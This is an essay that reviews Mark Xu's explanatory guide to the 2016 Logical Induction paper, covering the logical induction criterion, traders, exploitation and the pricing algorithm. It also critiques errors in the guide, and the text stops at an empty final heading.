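# Mark Xu's "An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction" as an example of explaining alignment research

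## The problem, the 2016 paper and the guide written to explain it

*An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction* is an essay by the AI alignment researcher Mark Xu for people "without much mathematical training". It explains *Logical Induction* (2016), a mathematical paper by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The paper is about how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it cannot yet prove or disprove. Xu posted the essay on 3 June 2021 on the discussion forum LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong lists it as a 24-minute read. Justis Mills edited the text and Sabrina Chwalek drew the graphics.

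Most of the guide's headings end with the number of the matching section in the paper, in brackets. The heading "Traders", for instance, carries the number 3.4, and section 3.4 gives the exact definition of a trader. This helps readers navigate a paper of more than 125 pages and seven appendices. No heading points to section 2 (notation) or section 6 (selected proofs), and only five of the paper's twelve subsections on properties have a counterpart in the guide. Xu leaves out calibration and the results about a reasoner's beliefs about its own beliefs, although those results are one of the three main claims in the paper's abstract. The guide mostly keeps the paper's order, but moves the source of proofs (3.2) ahead of the market (3.1).

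### Logical uncertainty

Xu begins with someone running a computer program and asking what it will output. If you have never seen the code, you lack information about the world and have to look to get it. Xu calls this empirical uncertainty and includes not knowing the weather or the time. If you have read the code and know that it prints the 173,498th digit of pi, you have all the information you need, but you still don't know the output because you haven't done the computation. This is logical uncertainty, as is not knowing whether 19,483 is prime or whether 1 January 2000 was a Monday.

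Garrabrant and his co-authors distinguish logical from empirical uncertainty slightly differently. In their example, you know the algorithm in both cases, and the empirical uncertainty is about the input, which might depend on a coin toss you didn't see. The difference matters little, and Xu's version is easier to picture.

Critch illustrated the contrast with numbers in *Logical Induction*, a set of slides by Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues that MIRI posted with a recording of one of Critch's talks. A sensible person gives a 10% probability to a ten-sided die landing on 7, whether they think for a minute, a day or without limit, because thinking does not help. The claim that the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7 also deserves about 10% after a minute, but perhaps 1% after a day and 0% in the end, even though no new observation has come in. Critch asked what rules these changing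 probabilities should follow as the thinking continues.

### Why ordinary Bayesian reasoning does not cover it

In the standard Bayesian theory of belief revision, a reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts it by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. Xu argues that this theory does not extend to logical uncertainty, and makes the case with a story. Xu puts a ball in each of two boxes, either both blue or both red. Alice gets one box and dresses to match her ball. Bob gets the other and travels to the ocean with his friend Carol if his ball is blue, or to the desert with his friend Dave if it is red. You then see Alice wearing red. She probably got a red ball, which means Bob probably did too, so you should now think that Bob and Dave have probably gone to the desert.

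Bayesian theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that an ideal reasoner instantly knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A person or a real computer has to make these inferences one by one, and will run out of time if there are enough of them.

The story conveys well how much computation Bayesian reasoning takes, but it leaves out a worse difficulty, which Garrabrant and colleagues describe near the start of their paper. Let φ stand for "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, in the logician's sense that the first cannot be true while the second is false. The laws of probability require that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same reasoning makes the Bayesian certain that it is false. The theory therefore doesn't allow any uncertainty about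 a digit of pi, however fast the reasoner is. A reader who knows only the Alice and Bob story could conclude that Bayesian reasoning works for mathematics but is slow.

Philosophers have known about the problem since at least 1950, when I. J. Good wrote about it. One repair is to apply the rule Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. As Garrabrant and colleagues observe, this does not specify what the probabilities should be before then, which is what matters to anyone who suspects a connection but cannot yet prove it.

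### What the paper achieved

The main result is a computable algorithm, one that a machine could in principle run, that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language and refines them as a slow process proves theorems. A trivial algorithm could do this by giving every proved statement probability 1, every disproved statement 0 and everything else ½. This result is harder because the algorithm learns to give high probabilities to provable statements and low ones to refutable statements long before the proofs arrive, provided that an efficient program can generate the statements. It also learns to assign about 10% to "this digit of pi is a 7" when it has no quick way to work the digit out. These properties and many others follow from one condition, the logical induction criterion, which treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and requires, roughly, that no efficient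 trading program can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. MIRI wanted such a theory because it hoped to reason about highly capable AI systems before anyone had built one. In his slides, Critch listed rational choice theory for modelling such a system as choosing actions well, and probability theory for modelling it as updating on evidence well. For a system that computes its updates with limited resources, he put a row of question marks in place of a theory's name.

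Soares gave a more concrete use in *New paper* (2016), MIRI's announcement of 12 September. Suppose an AI system tries to learn what a person wants by watching them, and the person makes a losing move at chess. A system that models people as perfect Bayesians has trouble avoiding the conclusion that the player wanted to lose. It needs a model of someone who knows the rules but has not worked out all their consequences. Soares was "cautiously optimistic" that the framework would help with problems of this sort, but the paper contains no alignment method. *Logical Induction* also acknowledges that its algorithm wastes computing resources, cannot choose which questions to think about, and has poor guarantees of how soon it will start to behave well. It describes the algorithm as theoretically interesting and "ultimately impractical".

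Both the paper and the guide rely on a comparison with *Solomonoff induction*, Ray Solomonoff's method from the 1960s for predicting a stream of observations. It considers every computer program that could produce the stream, gives simpler programs more weight, and drops those that get an observation wrong. No computer can carry it out, but many theorists treat it as the ideal way to handle uncertainty about empirical facts, and Soares presented the new algorithm as its counterpart for uncertainty about logic.

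The guide's title also comes from this comparison. Xu reasons that since people call Solomonoff's algorithm Solomonoff induction, Garrabrant's algorithm should be called Garrabrant induction. But Critch (2016) had already used the name for the criterion rather than the algorithm, in the abstract of a seminar talk at the University of Pennsylvania. In his slides, he calls the kind of reasoner a "Garrabrant inductor" and the algorithm "LIA2016".

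### Distillation and research debt

The guide is an example of what people in AI alignment call *distillation*, which means rewriting existing research so that more people can understand and use it. (Machine-learning engineers use the same word for something unrelated, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one.) The alignment use of the term owes much to *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay in the online journal Distill. Programmers speak of technical debt when they write code quickly in a way that causes trouble later. *Research Debt* argues that researchers do something similar when they publish an idea and leave every reader to work it out alone. The debt consists of poor explanations, half-digested ideas, bad notation, and the noise of more papers than anyone can easily sort through.

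Their argument for explaining research better is partly arithmetic. In a field of N people, each person's total effort is roughly a + bN, where a is the effort spent explaining their own ideas and b is the effort needed to understand one other person's work. Explaining more carefully raises a and lowers b, which is more worthwhile in a larger field. Olah, whose blog posts averaged over 100,000 readers, estimated that saving each reader one second saved about 30 hours in all. MIRI's paper would have had far fewer readers, but a better explanation could save each of them days.

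Olah and Carter write that a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so a field cannot leave the job to people who know less. *Distillation & Pedagogy*, LessWrong's index page on the subject, quotes their essay at length but has a looser definition, which only requires making a complex subject easier to understand. A faithful and readable summary meets that definition, but whether it meets Olah and Carter's standard depends on how much the writer has reworked the idea.

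### What a non-specialist could already read

Xu was not starting from nothing. MIRI had published several explanations along with the paper, and other people had added their own.

Soares's announcement was the most accessible of MIRI's texts. It lists nine properties of the new reasoners, with illustrations. In one, a mathematician like Ramanujan makes conjectures that are hard to prove but keep turning out true, so a good reasoner starts to believe them before seeing proofs. The announcement contains almost no argument for why any reasoner would have these properties. Soares warned that the claims were "all quite vague" and sent readers to the paper for the precise versions.

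He suggested that they start with an abridged version. Judging by an early draft, also titled *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), this version was shorter but not much less mathematical. The draft leaves most of the proofs to the long paper but keeps the formal apparatus. It gives eighteen definitions by the end of the section on setup, starting with a belief state, "a computable function from sentences to rational probabilities with finite support". It suited mathematically trained readers who were short of time. A year later, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented the criterion again for specialists in logic and computer science.

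About half of Critch's hour-long talk was meant for a wider audience. He planned to spend five minutes on the problem, ten on its importance to AI safety and other fields, thirty on technical results and fifteen on implications. The technical half is in mathematical notation. Critch's technical slides, *Logical Induction*, express the requirement that a reasoner never become certain of something unprovable as a condition on a limiting probability P∞(φ). In its November newsletter, MIRI (2016) announced a second introductory talk, which was for a graduate seminar and more detailed than the first.

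Within a week of the announcement, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan wrote about the work for readers outside MIRI's circle. Yuan (2016), *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, appeared on the n-Category Café, a group blog for research mathematicians, so Yuan could assume that readers knew what a model of Peano arithmetic is. The post explains the problem clearly and gives the criterion in a few sentences, with theorem numbers, but it doesn't explain how the inductor works. The first commenter, Jamie Vicary, complained that Yuan had "stopped just before the fun bit" and asked for that explanation. Another reader, Oscar Cunningham, gave one the same day in three short paragraphs.

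A more ambitious attempt was under way on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics. *Logical Induction (incomplete)* was meant to be read alongside the full paper and to go into more detail than the paper does. It has thousands of words on background, including Turing machines and the mathematics behind Solomonoff induction, and it works through the paper's list of things a good reasoner should do. The page has only empty headings where the definitions and proofs should begin.

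The last of these texts is Abram Demski's *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, which LessWrong dates to 16 February 2018. Demski wrote for people interested in practical rationality and asked what the theory implies about good human thinking. The post includes a helpful description of a prediction market in which a hypothesis earns credit only by moving the price in the right direction before others do. By Demski's own description, though, it gives only a minimal account of the theory itself. One self-described lay reader said it took them from total darkness to a heavy fog.

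By 2021 the YouTube channel Computerphile had also published a video. Among the written explanations, only Cunningham's comment under Yuan's post explained in ordinary English how the algorithm works, and it assumes the reader has heard of Brouwer's fixed point theorem.

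## How the guide builds up the logical induction criterion

Xu introduces the criterion through betting. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each fair according to a reasoner's own probabilities, that together guarantee the reasoner a loss. Xu cites the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that, under certain assumptions, a reasoner is safe from Dutch books if and only if its beliefs obey the axioms of probability.

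The guide gives the example of a reasoner who assigns a probability of 1/3 to a coin landing heads and 1/3 to it not landing heads, although the two should add up to 1. A trader can exploit this mistake if the probabilities are treated as share prices. Suppose a Heads share pays $1 if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and a Not Heads share does the reverse. The reasoner will sell either share for 1/3 of a dollar. A trader who buys one of each pays 2/3 of a dollar and collects $1 however the coin lands, so the reasoner loses 1/3 of a dollar. If the two probabilities added up to more than 1, the trader would sell both shares instead.

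The betting odds make Xu's example confusing because it is unclear which side of each bet the reasoner takes. The reasoner considers both "a 2:1 bet that the coin is Heads" and the same bet on Not Heads fair, and so loses $1. If the reasoner backs Heads by risking $1 to win $2, the bet is fair at a probability of 1/3, but making the same bet on Not Heads then guarantees a gain of $1. If the reasoner backs each outcome by risking $2 to win $1, the two bets together lose $1, but neither looks fair to the reasoner, because each has an expected value of 1/3 × $1 − 2/3 × $2 = −$1. The example works only if the reasoner bets *against* both Heads and Not Heads, risking $2 to win $1 each time.

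The guide's preceding paragraph is misleading. Xu describes someone who stakes $2 against $1 on heads and $2 against $1 on tails, which would look fair to a person who gave each outcome a probability of 2/3. Readers who keep this example in mind will be puzzled, and one commenter objected that it was "not clear why you would think that bet is fair". Share prices remove the ambiguity, but Xu doesn't introduce them until two headings later.

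### From "no Dutch book exists" to "no one can find one quickly"

De Finetti's standard is too high for a reasoner with limited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookmaker can exploit a reasoner by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. If you would buy or sell a bet on some digit of pi at 10 cents, anyone who has computed the digit can take your money without risk. To be safe from every such person, you would have to be logically omniscient.

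In practice, some Dutch books are harder to find than others, but the old standard treats them all as equally easy to find. Xu's central move in the guide is to replace the demand that no Dutch book exist with the demand that no one can compute one efficiently, meaning in time that grows at most as a polynomial in the day number. Both Xu and the paper acknowledge that the choice of polynomials is a convenience. A tighter time limit for the opponents would allow faster but "dumber" reasoners.

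This is the right idea for a newcomer to start from, and the paper's introduction explains it in nearly the same way. But it is imprecise. Xu admits a few headings later that a bounded reasoner will be open to a Dutch book on any given day, so a single loss cannot count as a failure. The reasoner fails if some efficient program can keep making money from it forever, and stating that precisely takes four more definitions.

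### The deductive process and the market

The reasoner learns from a stream of proved statements called the *deductive process*. Xu compares the reasoner, who learns to anticipate the next statements, to a forecaster who watches the world and learns to expect the sunrise. Xu's examples of deductive processes are peer-reviewed publications, proofs generated by brute force, and the consensus of a mathematical community.

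In the paper, a deductive process is a computable nested sequence D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ … of finite sets of statements, which means that a program can produce each day's set and no statement is ever removed. Two of Xu's three examples do not strictly fit this definition, because journals retract papers and communities change their minds. The paper's illustration, an official database of machine-checked proofs, comes closer. The mismatch does little harm because Xu soon settles on a single example, which is also the paper's main one, and gives it the friendlier name Peano Prover. By day n, Peano Prover has output every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

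Xu then explains markets, starting with ordinary goods and moving on to prediction markets. An asset might pay $1 if the sky is blue on 1 January 2025, and someone who thinks this 80% likely will buy it below 80 cents and sell it above that. Large markets have market makers, dealers who will trade with anyone. Xu's example is a gold dealer who buys an ounce at $1,000 and sells at $1,010. The reasoner becomes a dealer in every mathematical statement. Unlike the gold dealer, it buys and sells at the same price, which is its probability for the statement.

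The formal definition describes a market without dealers or customers, as a computable sequence of pricings (P₁, P₂, P₃, …). Each pricing gives every statement a rational number between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a large spreadsheet with a row for each statement and a column for each day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. Xu's dealer better explains why a bad probability loses money, but the spreadsheet makes it clearer that the criterion judges the whole infinite table rather than any one day's beliefs. The reasoner sets the prices and the traders can only respond to them, though Xu's remarks on prediction markets could suggest that prices emerge from bargaining among traders.

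### Traders

Xu defines a trader as a function that takes the day number n and returns that day's trading strategy. The strategy is a "particularly nice (including continuous)" function that turns the price history into a finite list of buy and sell orders.

The paper writes a strategy as

T = c + ξ₁φ₁ + … + ξₖφₖ

Each φ is a statement, each ξ is the number of shares to buy (negative if the trader sells), and c is the cash that changes hands. If a trader buys three shares of φ at 40 cents and sells two shares of ψ at 30 cents, the trade is written as −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. The ξs are formulas built from the prices so far, including that day's, using only rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maximums and a form of division that never divides by zero. One example is "the price of φ on day 6 minus the price of ψ on day 7, or zero if that is negative". If those prices are 50 and 20 cents, the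 formula gives 0.3 shares.

Xu was right to replace all this with "nice" and a footnote to the definition. The paper describes the list of permitted operations as "somewhat arbitrary", provided that strategies are continuous, short enough to write down in polynomial time, and expressive enough to detect bad prices. Garrabrant and colleagues made a similar cut in their shorter paper for specialists, where they described a strategy only as a continuous function "expressed in some computable language".

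Continuity, however, does restrict which strategies are allowed. The algorithm needs it to set prices, and one of Xu's two examples violates it. A strategy that buys three shares of "1+1=2" on odd-numbered days is fine. Another, which buys six shares of whichever is cheaper, "1+2=3" or "2+1=3", is not continuous. As the two prices cross, the order for "1+2=3" jumps from six shares to none, however small the change in price. The paper has a similar example that is continuous. It compares a statement with its double negation, buys as many shares of the cheaper one as the difference in price, and sells the same number of the more expensive one. If the prices are 40 and 45 cents, it buys 0.05 of a share of one and sells 0.05 of a share of the other, and the order shrinks smoothly to zero as the gap closes. Xu doesn't explain what continuity means at this point, so the guide's intended readers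 are unlikely to notice the mistake.

### Worlds and what a portfolio is worth

To tell whether a trader is winning, you have to value shares in statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. Xu does this by imagining worlds, each of which assigns true or false to every statement. A Bayesian would keep only the worlds consistent with the evidence.

Xu uses two statements about the 173,498th digit of pi to show why this does not work for logic. EVEN is the statement that the digit is even, and ODD that it is odd. The axioms of arithmetic already determine which is true. Requiring full logical consistency would therefore eliminate every world with the wrong answer on the first day, and only someone who had computed the digit could tell which worlds were left. So a world counts as *plausible* if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. A plausible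 world can make EVEN and ODD both true, because seeing the conflict takes some arithmetic, but it cannot make EVEN and "not EVEN" both true, because that conflict is in their form.

A small calculation, which is not in the guide, illustrates the rule. Suppose shares of EVEN and ODD each cost a third of a dollar, and a trader buys one of each. At first, both statements are true in one plausible world and both are false in another, so the trader could gain $1.33 or lose $0.67. Once the deductive process outputs the statement that exactly one of them is true, those two worlds are no longer plausible. In every remaining world, the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains $0.33. As in the coin example, the trader is guaranteed a profit, but here only after a proof arrives.

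Xu's practical reason for the looser rule is that the reasoner can check whether a given world satisfies it. This claim is slightly too strong, because a world covers infinitely many statements and, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, a reasoner can only check a finite part of one. The example still explains well a definition that many readers of the paper could easily pass over.

### Exploitation

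The paper's definition of exploitation collects every value that a trader's holdings could have, on any day n, in any world that is plausible on that day:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

The trader exploits the market if this set of values has a lower bound but no upper bound. Xu accurately translates the formula to mean that there is a sequence of plausible worlds, one for each day, in which the trader makes unlimited money, and no such sequence in which it loses an unlimited amount.

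Xu gives the example of a trader that pays $0.50 every day for a statement that the deductive process will output ten days later. After n days the trader has spent n/2 dollars. In the best plausible world, every statement it has bought is true, so its holdings are worth n dollars and it is up n/2. In the worst, every unproved statement is false. None of its statements has been proved during the first ten days, so the trader is down n/2. From the tenth day on, ten statements are always unproved, which cost $5 in total, and the other n − 10 have each earned $0.50. The worst value is then (n − 10)/2 − 5 = n/2 − 10.

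| Day | Spent so far | Statements with proofs | Worst plausible value | Best plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | 0 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | 0 | −$5.00 | $5.00 |
| 11 | $5.50 | 1 | −$4.50 | $5.50 |
| 20 | $10.00 | 10 | $0.00 | $10.00 |
| 100 | $50.00 | 90 | $40.00 | $50.00 |

The trader's loss never passes $5 and its gain has no limit, so it exploits the market. This result depends on the fixed delay between purchase and proof. If the proof of the statement bought on day i arrived only on day 3i, about a third of the purchases would have paid off after n days, and the worst plausible value would be about −n/6, which keeps falling as n grows. That trader would not exploit the market, even though every statement it bought was true. A successful trader has to limit how much money it has tied up in unproved statements at any one time.

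Xu's section on markets simplifies what makes shares valuable, and the simplified account doesn't cover every case. In it, the reasoner must buy a statement at $1 once the deductive process shows it to be true, and sell it at $0 once the process shows it to be false. This gives beginners a concrete reason why shares have value, and Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar picture in their paper. But they call theirs "illustrative but incomplete" and give an example it doesn't cover. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Neither statement is provable, but "φ or ψ" is. Once that is proved, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10. By the paper's definition, the trader has made at least $5, although no one will ever have to buy its shares at $1. Xu's later definition of exploitation handles this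 case correctly, but he never tells readers that it replaces the earlier account.

Xu also describes the move from Dutch books to exploitation as relaxing a "guaranteed" unlimited loss to an "expected" one. "Expected" should be "possible", because the definition of exploitation doesn't average over outcomes. By the reasoner's own probabilities, every trade has an expected value of zero, since the prices are those probabilities.

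Xu then uses these pieces to state the criterion in almost the same words as the paper. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process.

### An objection from the limit

On 4 June 2021, the day after the guide appeared, a commenter raised a problem with the criterion itself. A logical inductor's price for each statement converges to a limit. A reasoner that posted these limiting prices every day would fail the criterion, though one might expect it to be the best reasoner of all.

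The result comes from *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post by a forum user called Diffractor that was online by April 2018. It considers statements about the first m digits of an endless string of 0s and 1s. For each m there are 2ᵐ possibilities. The deductive process proves that exactly one is true but never which one, so their prices must add up to $1. When m is 10, at least one of the 1,024 statements must therefore cost no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. A trader goes through all the statements for every m, each day selling what it holds and buying $1 worth of the next statement. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and can never be down by more than $1. But when it reaches the cheap statement at m = 10, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world. At m = 20 it buys over a million, and the possible gain keeps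 growing without limit as m increases. This strategy is unsafe against an ordinary logical inductor, because prices move and the trader cannot count on recovering its dollar.

The result also shows a gap in the guide's opening idea. The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability, so by de Finetti's theorem there is no Dutch book against them, yet an efficient trader exploits them. The criterion therefore rules out more than Dutch books that someone could find efficiently. Diffractor's post separates two requirements: a reasoner must not allow riskless profits, and it must not price a statement far too low when the statement might be true. The Dutch book story covers only the first. Xu's example of a ten-day trader doesn't show the difference, because that trader eventually profits in every plausible world.

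Diffractor thought the result suggested that the criterion might be too strong, and proposed two ways to weaken it. One would ignore gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero. The other would require the trader's value to grow towards infinity and stay high, since the trader in the example is at −$1 most of the time and only occasionally spikes. A commenter on that post sketched an argument that constant prices would still fail the criterion after the second change. A trader could buy a series of increasingly long "and" statements, spending 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the nth, which costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. It would spend no more than $1 in total and gain without limit if all the statements were true together.

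In the comments on Xu's guide, another commenter replied that the result was "puzzling but far from damning". This commenter described a weaker criterion that does accept constant prices, and gave Sam Eisenstat most of the credit for the proof of a theorem about it. According to the theorem, if a rule for turning a deductive process's output so far into prices meets the weaker criterion for *every* deductive process, it also meets the original one. Weakening the criterion would therefore add only prices tailored to one particular process, which the commenter called replacing induction with "simple foreknowledge". On this view, the paper's mistake was to define success relative to a single deductive process, when the interesting achievement is an algorithm that works for all of them.

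The reply is hard to assess because its author called the work unpublished, stated the theorem from memory, and said it might need further technical assumptions. When someone later asked whether a write-up existed, the answer was "not yet". The point about foreknowledge is persuasive even without the theorem. If constant prices are eventually right about Peano arithmetic, they must be right on the first day, before any proof has arrived. No program can produce such prices, because it would have to separate every provable statement from every refutable one, which logicians know to be impossible.

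## How the guide argues for the properties and the algorithm

Xu argues for each property of a logical inductor by supposing that the prices lack it and describing a trader who would then profit without limit. Since the criterion rules out such profit for any efficient trader, the prices must have the property. For instance, if every 139th digit of pi turned out to be a 7, a trader could keep buying statements that these digits are 7 for as long as they cost noticeably less than $1. Their prices must therefore rise towards $1.

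Garrabrant and colleagues sketch many of their proofs like this before giving the full versions. Both they and Xu warn that some of the sketched traders switch abruptly between buying and selling, which the definition of a trader forbids. The full proofs make these switches gradual.

### Prices that settle down

The simplest property is convergence, meaning that the price of each statement approaches a limit. Xu argues that if it did not, the price would swing around some point forever, and a trader could profit by buying at a high point and selling at a low one. Xu has the trades backwards, since a trader who followed this rule while the price moved between 40 and 60 cents would lose 20 cents on every swing. The trader in the paper buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, gaining 20 cents each time.

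A reader quoted this passage in the comments and asked whether the trader would have to predict the swings, but didn't mention the reversal. Another commenter explained that it wouldn't, since a program can have the two price levels written into it and only has to wait for the price to reach them. Nobody needs to know the right levels in advance, because the criterion rules out exploitation by any efficient trader, including whichever one happens to contain the right numbers.

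The full proof also addresses a problem that Xu doesn't mention. A trader that bought a share on every day of low prices might buy 10 shares before one rise, 100 before the next and 1,000 before the one after that. It would profit each time, but its possible losses would keep growing, so it would not exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limit their trader to one share. With the prices above, it starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and owns the full share once the price is below 40.

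### Learning theorems before their proofs arrive

If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, no matter how long each theorem takes to prove. Both texts call this learning "in a timely manner".

In Xu's example, the nth theorem has a proof of 10ⁿ⁻¹ characters, so Peano Prover outputs it on day 10ⁿ⁻¹. Xu supposes that the price of theorem n on day n is always at least some fixed amount ε below $1, and describes a trader who buys theorem n on day n. Since every theorem is true, Xu concludes that the trader makes a profit of ε each day and exploits the market.

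This trader doesn't exploit the market, because it buys theorems much faster than the proofs arrive, so its possible losses have no limit. If the price is always 90 cents, by day 100 the trader has spent $90, but only three of its hundred theorems have proofs. Unless the form of the statements proved so far settles some of the others, there is a plausible world in which the other 97 are false and the trader is down $87. By day 1,000 it has spent $900, only four of its theorems have proofs, and it could be down $896.

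The trader has to wait for its last purchase to pay off before it buys again. In Xu's example, it buys theorem 2 on day 2 and waits until it is proved on day 10. It then buys theorem 11 on day 11 and waits until day 10,000,000,000. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, and it gains 10 cents per purchase without end, so it exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fix in both their sketch and their full proof, where the trader never has more than one share outstanding. The trader must also check efficiently which proofs have arrived. On day n it runs each check for only n steps, and if a check hasn't finished by then, it treats the theorem as still unproved.

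The repair shows how weak the word "timely" is. The patient trader's gains are unlimited but extremely slow, so a market could misprice these theorems for a very long time before the trader made even $1. The paper proves that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which its price will stay close to $1.

Xu's next step is sound because an efficient program that lists the theorems can also list every second one. The inductor must therefore eventually learn the theorems at two a day, n² by day n, or any other polynomial rate.

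In the paper, timely learning follows from a more general result about sequences that look random to the inductor. If one in ten statements of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" is true, and no efficient method can pick out a group with a different proportion, the prices of these statements approach 10 cents. Xu correctly has the trader for this case buy below that price and sell above it, but the trader also needs to wait for its earlier bets to be settled.

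### Exclusive pairs and unprovable statements

Suppose next that exactly one statement in each of a sequence of pairs is true. Xu argues that the two prices must come to add up to $1, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying both statements when the total is above $1 and selling both when it is below. This is also backwards. If EVEN and ODD each cost 55 cents, a trader who buys both pays $1.10 for a pair worth $1. The trader in the paper sells both and keeps the extra 10 cents. It doesn't have to find out which statement is true, but it does wait for a proof that exactly one is, since until then there are plausible worlds in which both are true and it owes $2.

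Xu illustrates this with the parity of a single digit of pi, and writes that the inductor "quickly learns" to make the two prices add up to $1. But the theorem guarantees this only in the limit, over an infinite sequence of such pairs. It gives no time by which the prices of any particular pair will add up to $1.

Xu's discussion of non-dogmatism explains why a logical inductor's prices aren't guaranteed to be good on any particular day. Traders can buy and sell only a finite amount each day, so a finite number of days with terrible prices costs the reasoner only a finite amount. You could set every price to $1 for a day, and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor. A logical inductor can therefore break Cromwell's rule, which says that a reasoner should never give a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic has not settled. But the limit of a statement's price must be above $0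 if the deductive process never refutes the statement, and below $1 if the process never proves it.

Xu's trader works as described when the price of a statement falls towards $0 although no refutation ever arrives. The trader buys one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than $1. Since there is always a plausible world in which the statement is true, its holdings could be worth k dollars after k purchases, and it exploits the market. This is the only one of these arguments in which Xu limits the trader's spending.

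The passage seems to have been wrong at first. A commenter described a version in which the price of an unprovable statement rose to $1 and the trader bought shares at tiny prices, and suggested the wording the guide now uses. The guide still contains the two reversed trades.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Xu condenses about nine pages of the paper on the algorithm into seven paragraphs. The first task is to stop a single trader from making money. For example, a trader might order 3(0.7 − p) shares of a statement when its price is p dollars. It buys 0.6 of a share at $0.50 and sells 0.6 at $0.90. At $0.70 it does nothing, so the reasoner can safely set the price there. Xu reasons that a continuous order that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between.

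The argument doesn't work for a trader that buys one share at any price. Xu asserts that every trader would sell at some price, but this one never sells. Xu has already allowed for this exception, though, by letting traders buy at about $1 or sell at about $0. If the price is $1, the trader pays $1 for a share that can never be worth more.

Garrabrant and colleagues cover both cases with one rule for adjusting a price:

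new price = max(0, min(1, p + order))

A price that this rule leaves unchanged is safe. For the 70-cent trader, that price is 0.7, and for the constant buyer it is 1. With many statements, the order for each can depend on the prices of all the others, so the reasoner needs a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that such a list exists if the orders are continuous.

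The theorem doesn't give a way to find the list, and applying the rule repeatedly may not help. If the 70-cent trader faces a price of 50 cents, the rule moves the price to $1, then to 10 cents, then back to $1, and so on forever. As Xu notes, the algorithm instead uses brute force, trying one list of fractions after another until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever statements are true. At a price of 2/3, for example, the 70-cent trader buys a tenth of a share and could gain 3.3 cents. That is acceptable on day 4, when the limit is 6.25 cents, but not on day 5, when the limit is 3.125 cents.

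### Combining all the traders

To defend against every efficient trader at once, the algorithm combines them into one, which both texts call a trading firm. In Xu's version, the firm takes on one new trader a day from a list of all those that can lose at most $1. It multiplies the orders of the first by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on. If the 70-cent trader is first on the list and the constant buyer second, the firm's order on day 2 is

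½ × 3(0.7 − p) + ¼ = 1.3 − 1.5p

This is zero when p is about 0.87, because at that price the firm sells a quarter of a share for the 70-cent trader and buys a quarter for the constant buyer.

Suppose that some trader, say the fifth on the list, could exploit the market. The firm receives 1/32 of that trader's gains, which is still unlimited, and the other traders can lose at most $1 between them, so the firm would exploit the market as well. But the reasoner sets prices so that the firm gains at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to no more than $1. This is a contradiction, so no trader on the list can exploit the market. The reasoner can limit the firm's gains in this way because it has the firm's complete formula for each day before it sets that day's prices.

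Xu's sketch is easy to follow and gets the structure of the proof right, but it leaves out how the algorithm limits each trader's losses. Without that limit, one trader's losses could outweigh another's gains, and the firm might fail to exploit a market that one of its members could. Xu says in one footnote that it isn't obvious how a program could list only the traders with limited losses, and in another that the description of the firm is simplified.

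Garrabrant and colleagues get around the problem by listing all efficient traders and giving each a budget. Suppose the constant buyer has a budget of $1 and the price is 60 cents every day. On day 1 it buys a share and could lose 60 cents. That leaves 40 cents, so on day 2 the algorithm cuts its order to two-thirds of a share. If no proof has arrived by then, the algorithm blocks all its later trades, because without the cut it would have risked $1.20. A budget can also stop a good trader too early. Xu's ten-day trader, for example, is down by as much as $5 at one point. The firm therefore includes a copy of every trader for every whole number of dollars, and the ten-day trader's $6 copy trades without interference. The kth trader with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and the whole firm can lose at most $2.

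Without the budgets, readers also can't see how the algorithm learns from proofs. The search for safe prices protects the reasoner in every world, plausible or not, so it doesn't use the deductive process. The algorithm uses proofs only to calculate how much each trader could lose in a plausible world. Once a statement has a proof, traders who keep betting against it use up their budgets, while traders who bought it cheaply have certain gains and can keep buying, which pushes the price towards $1.

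### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

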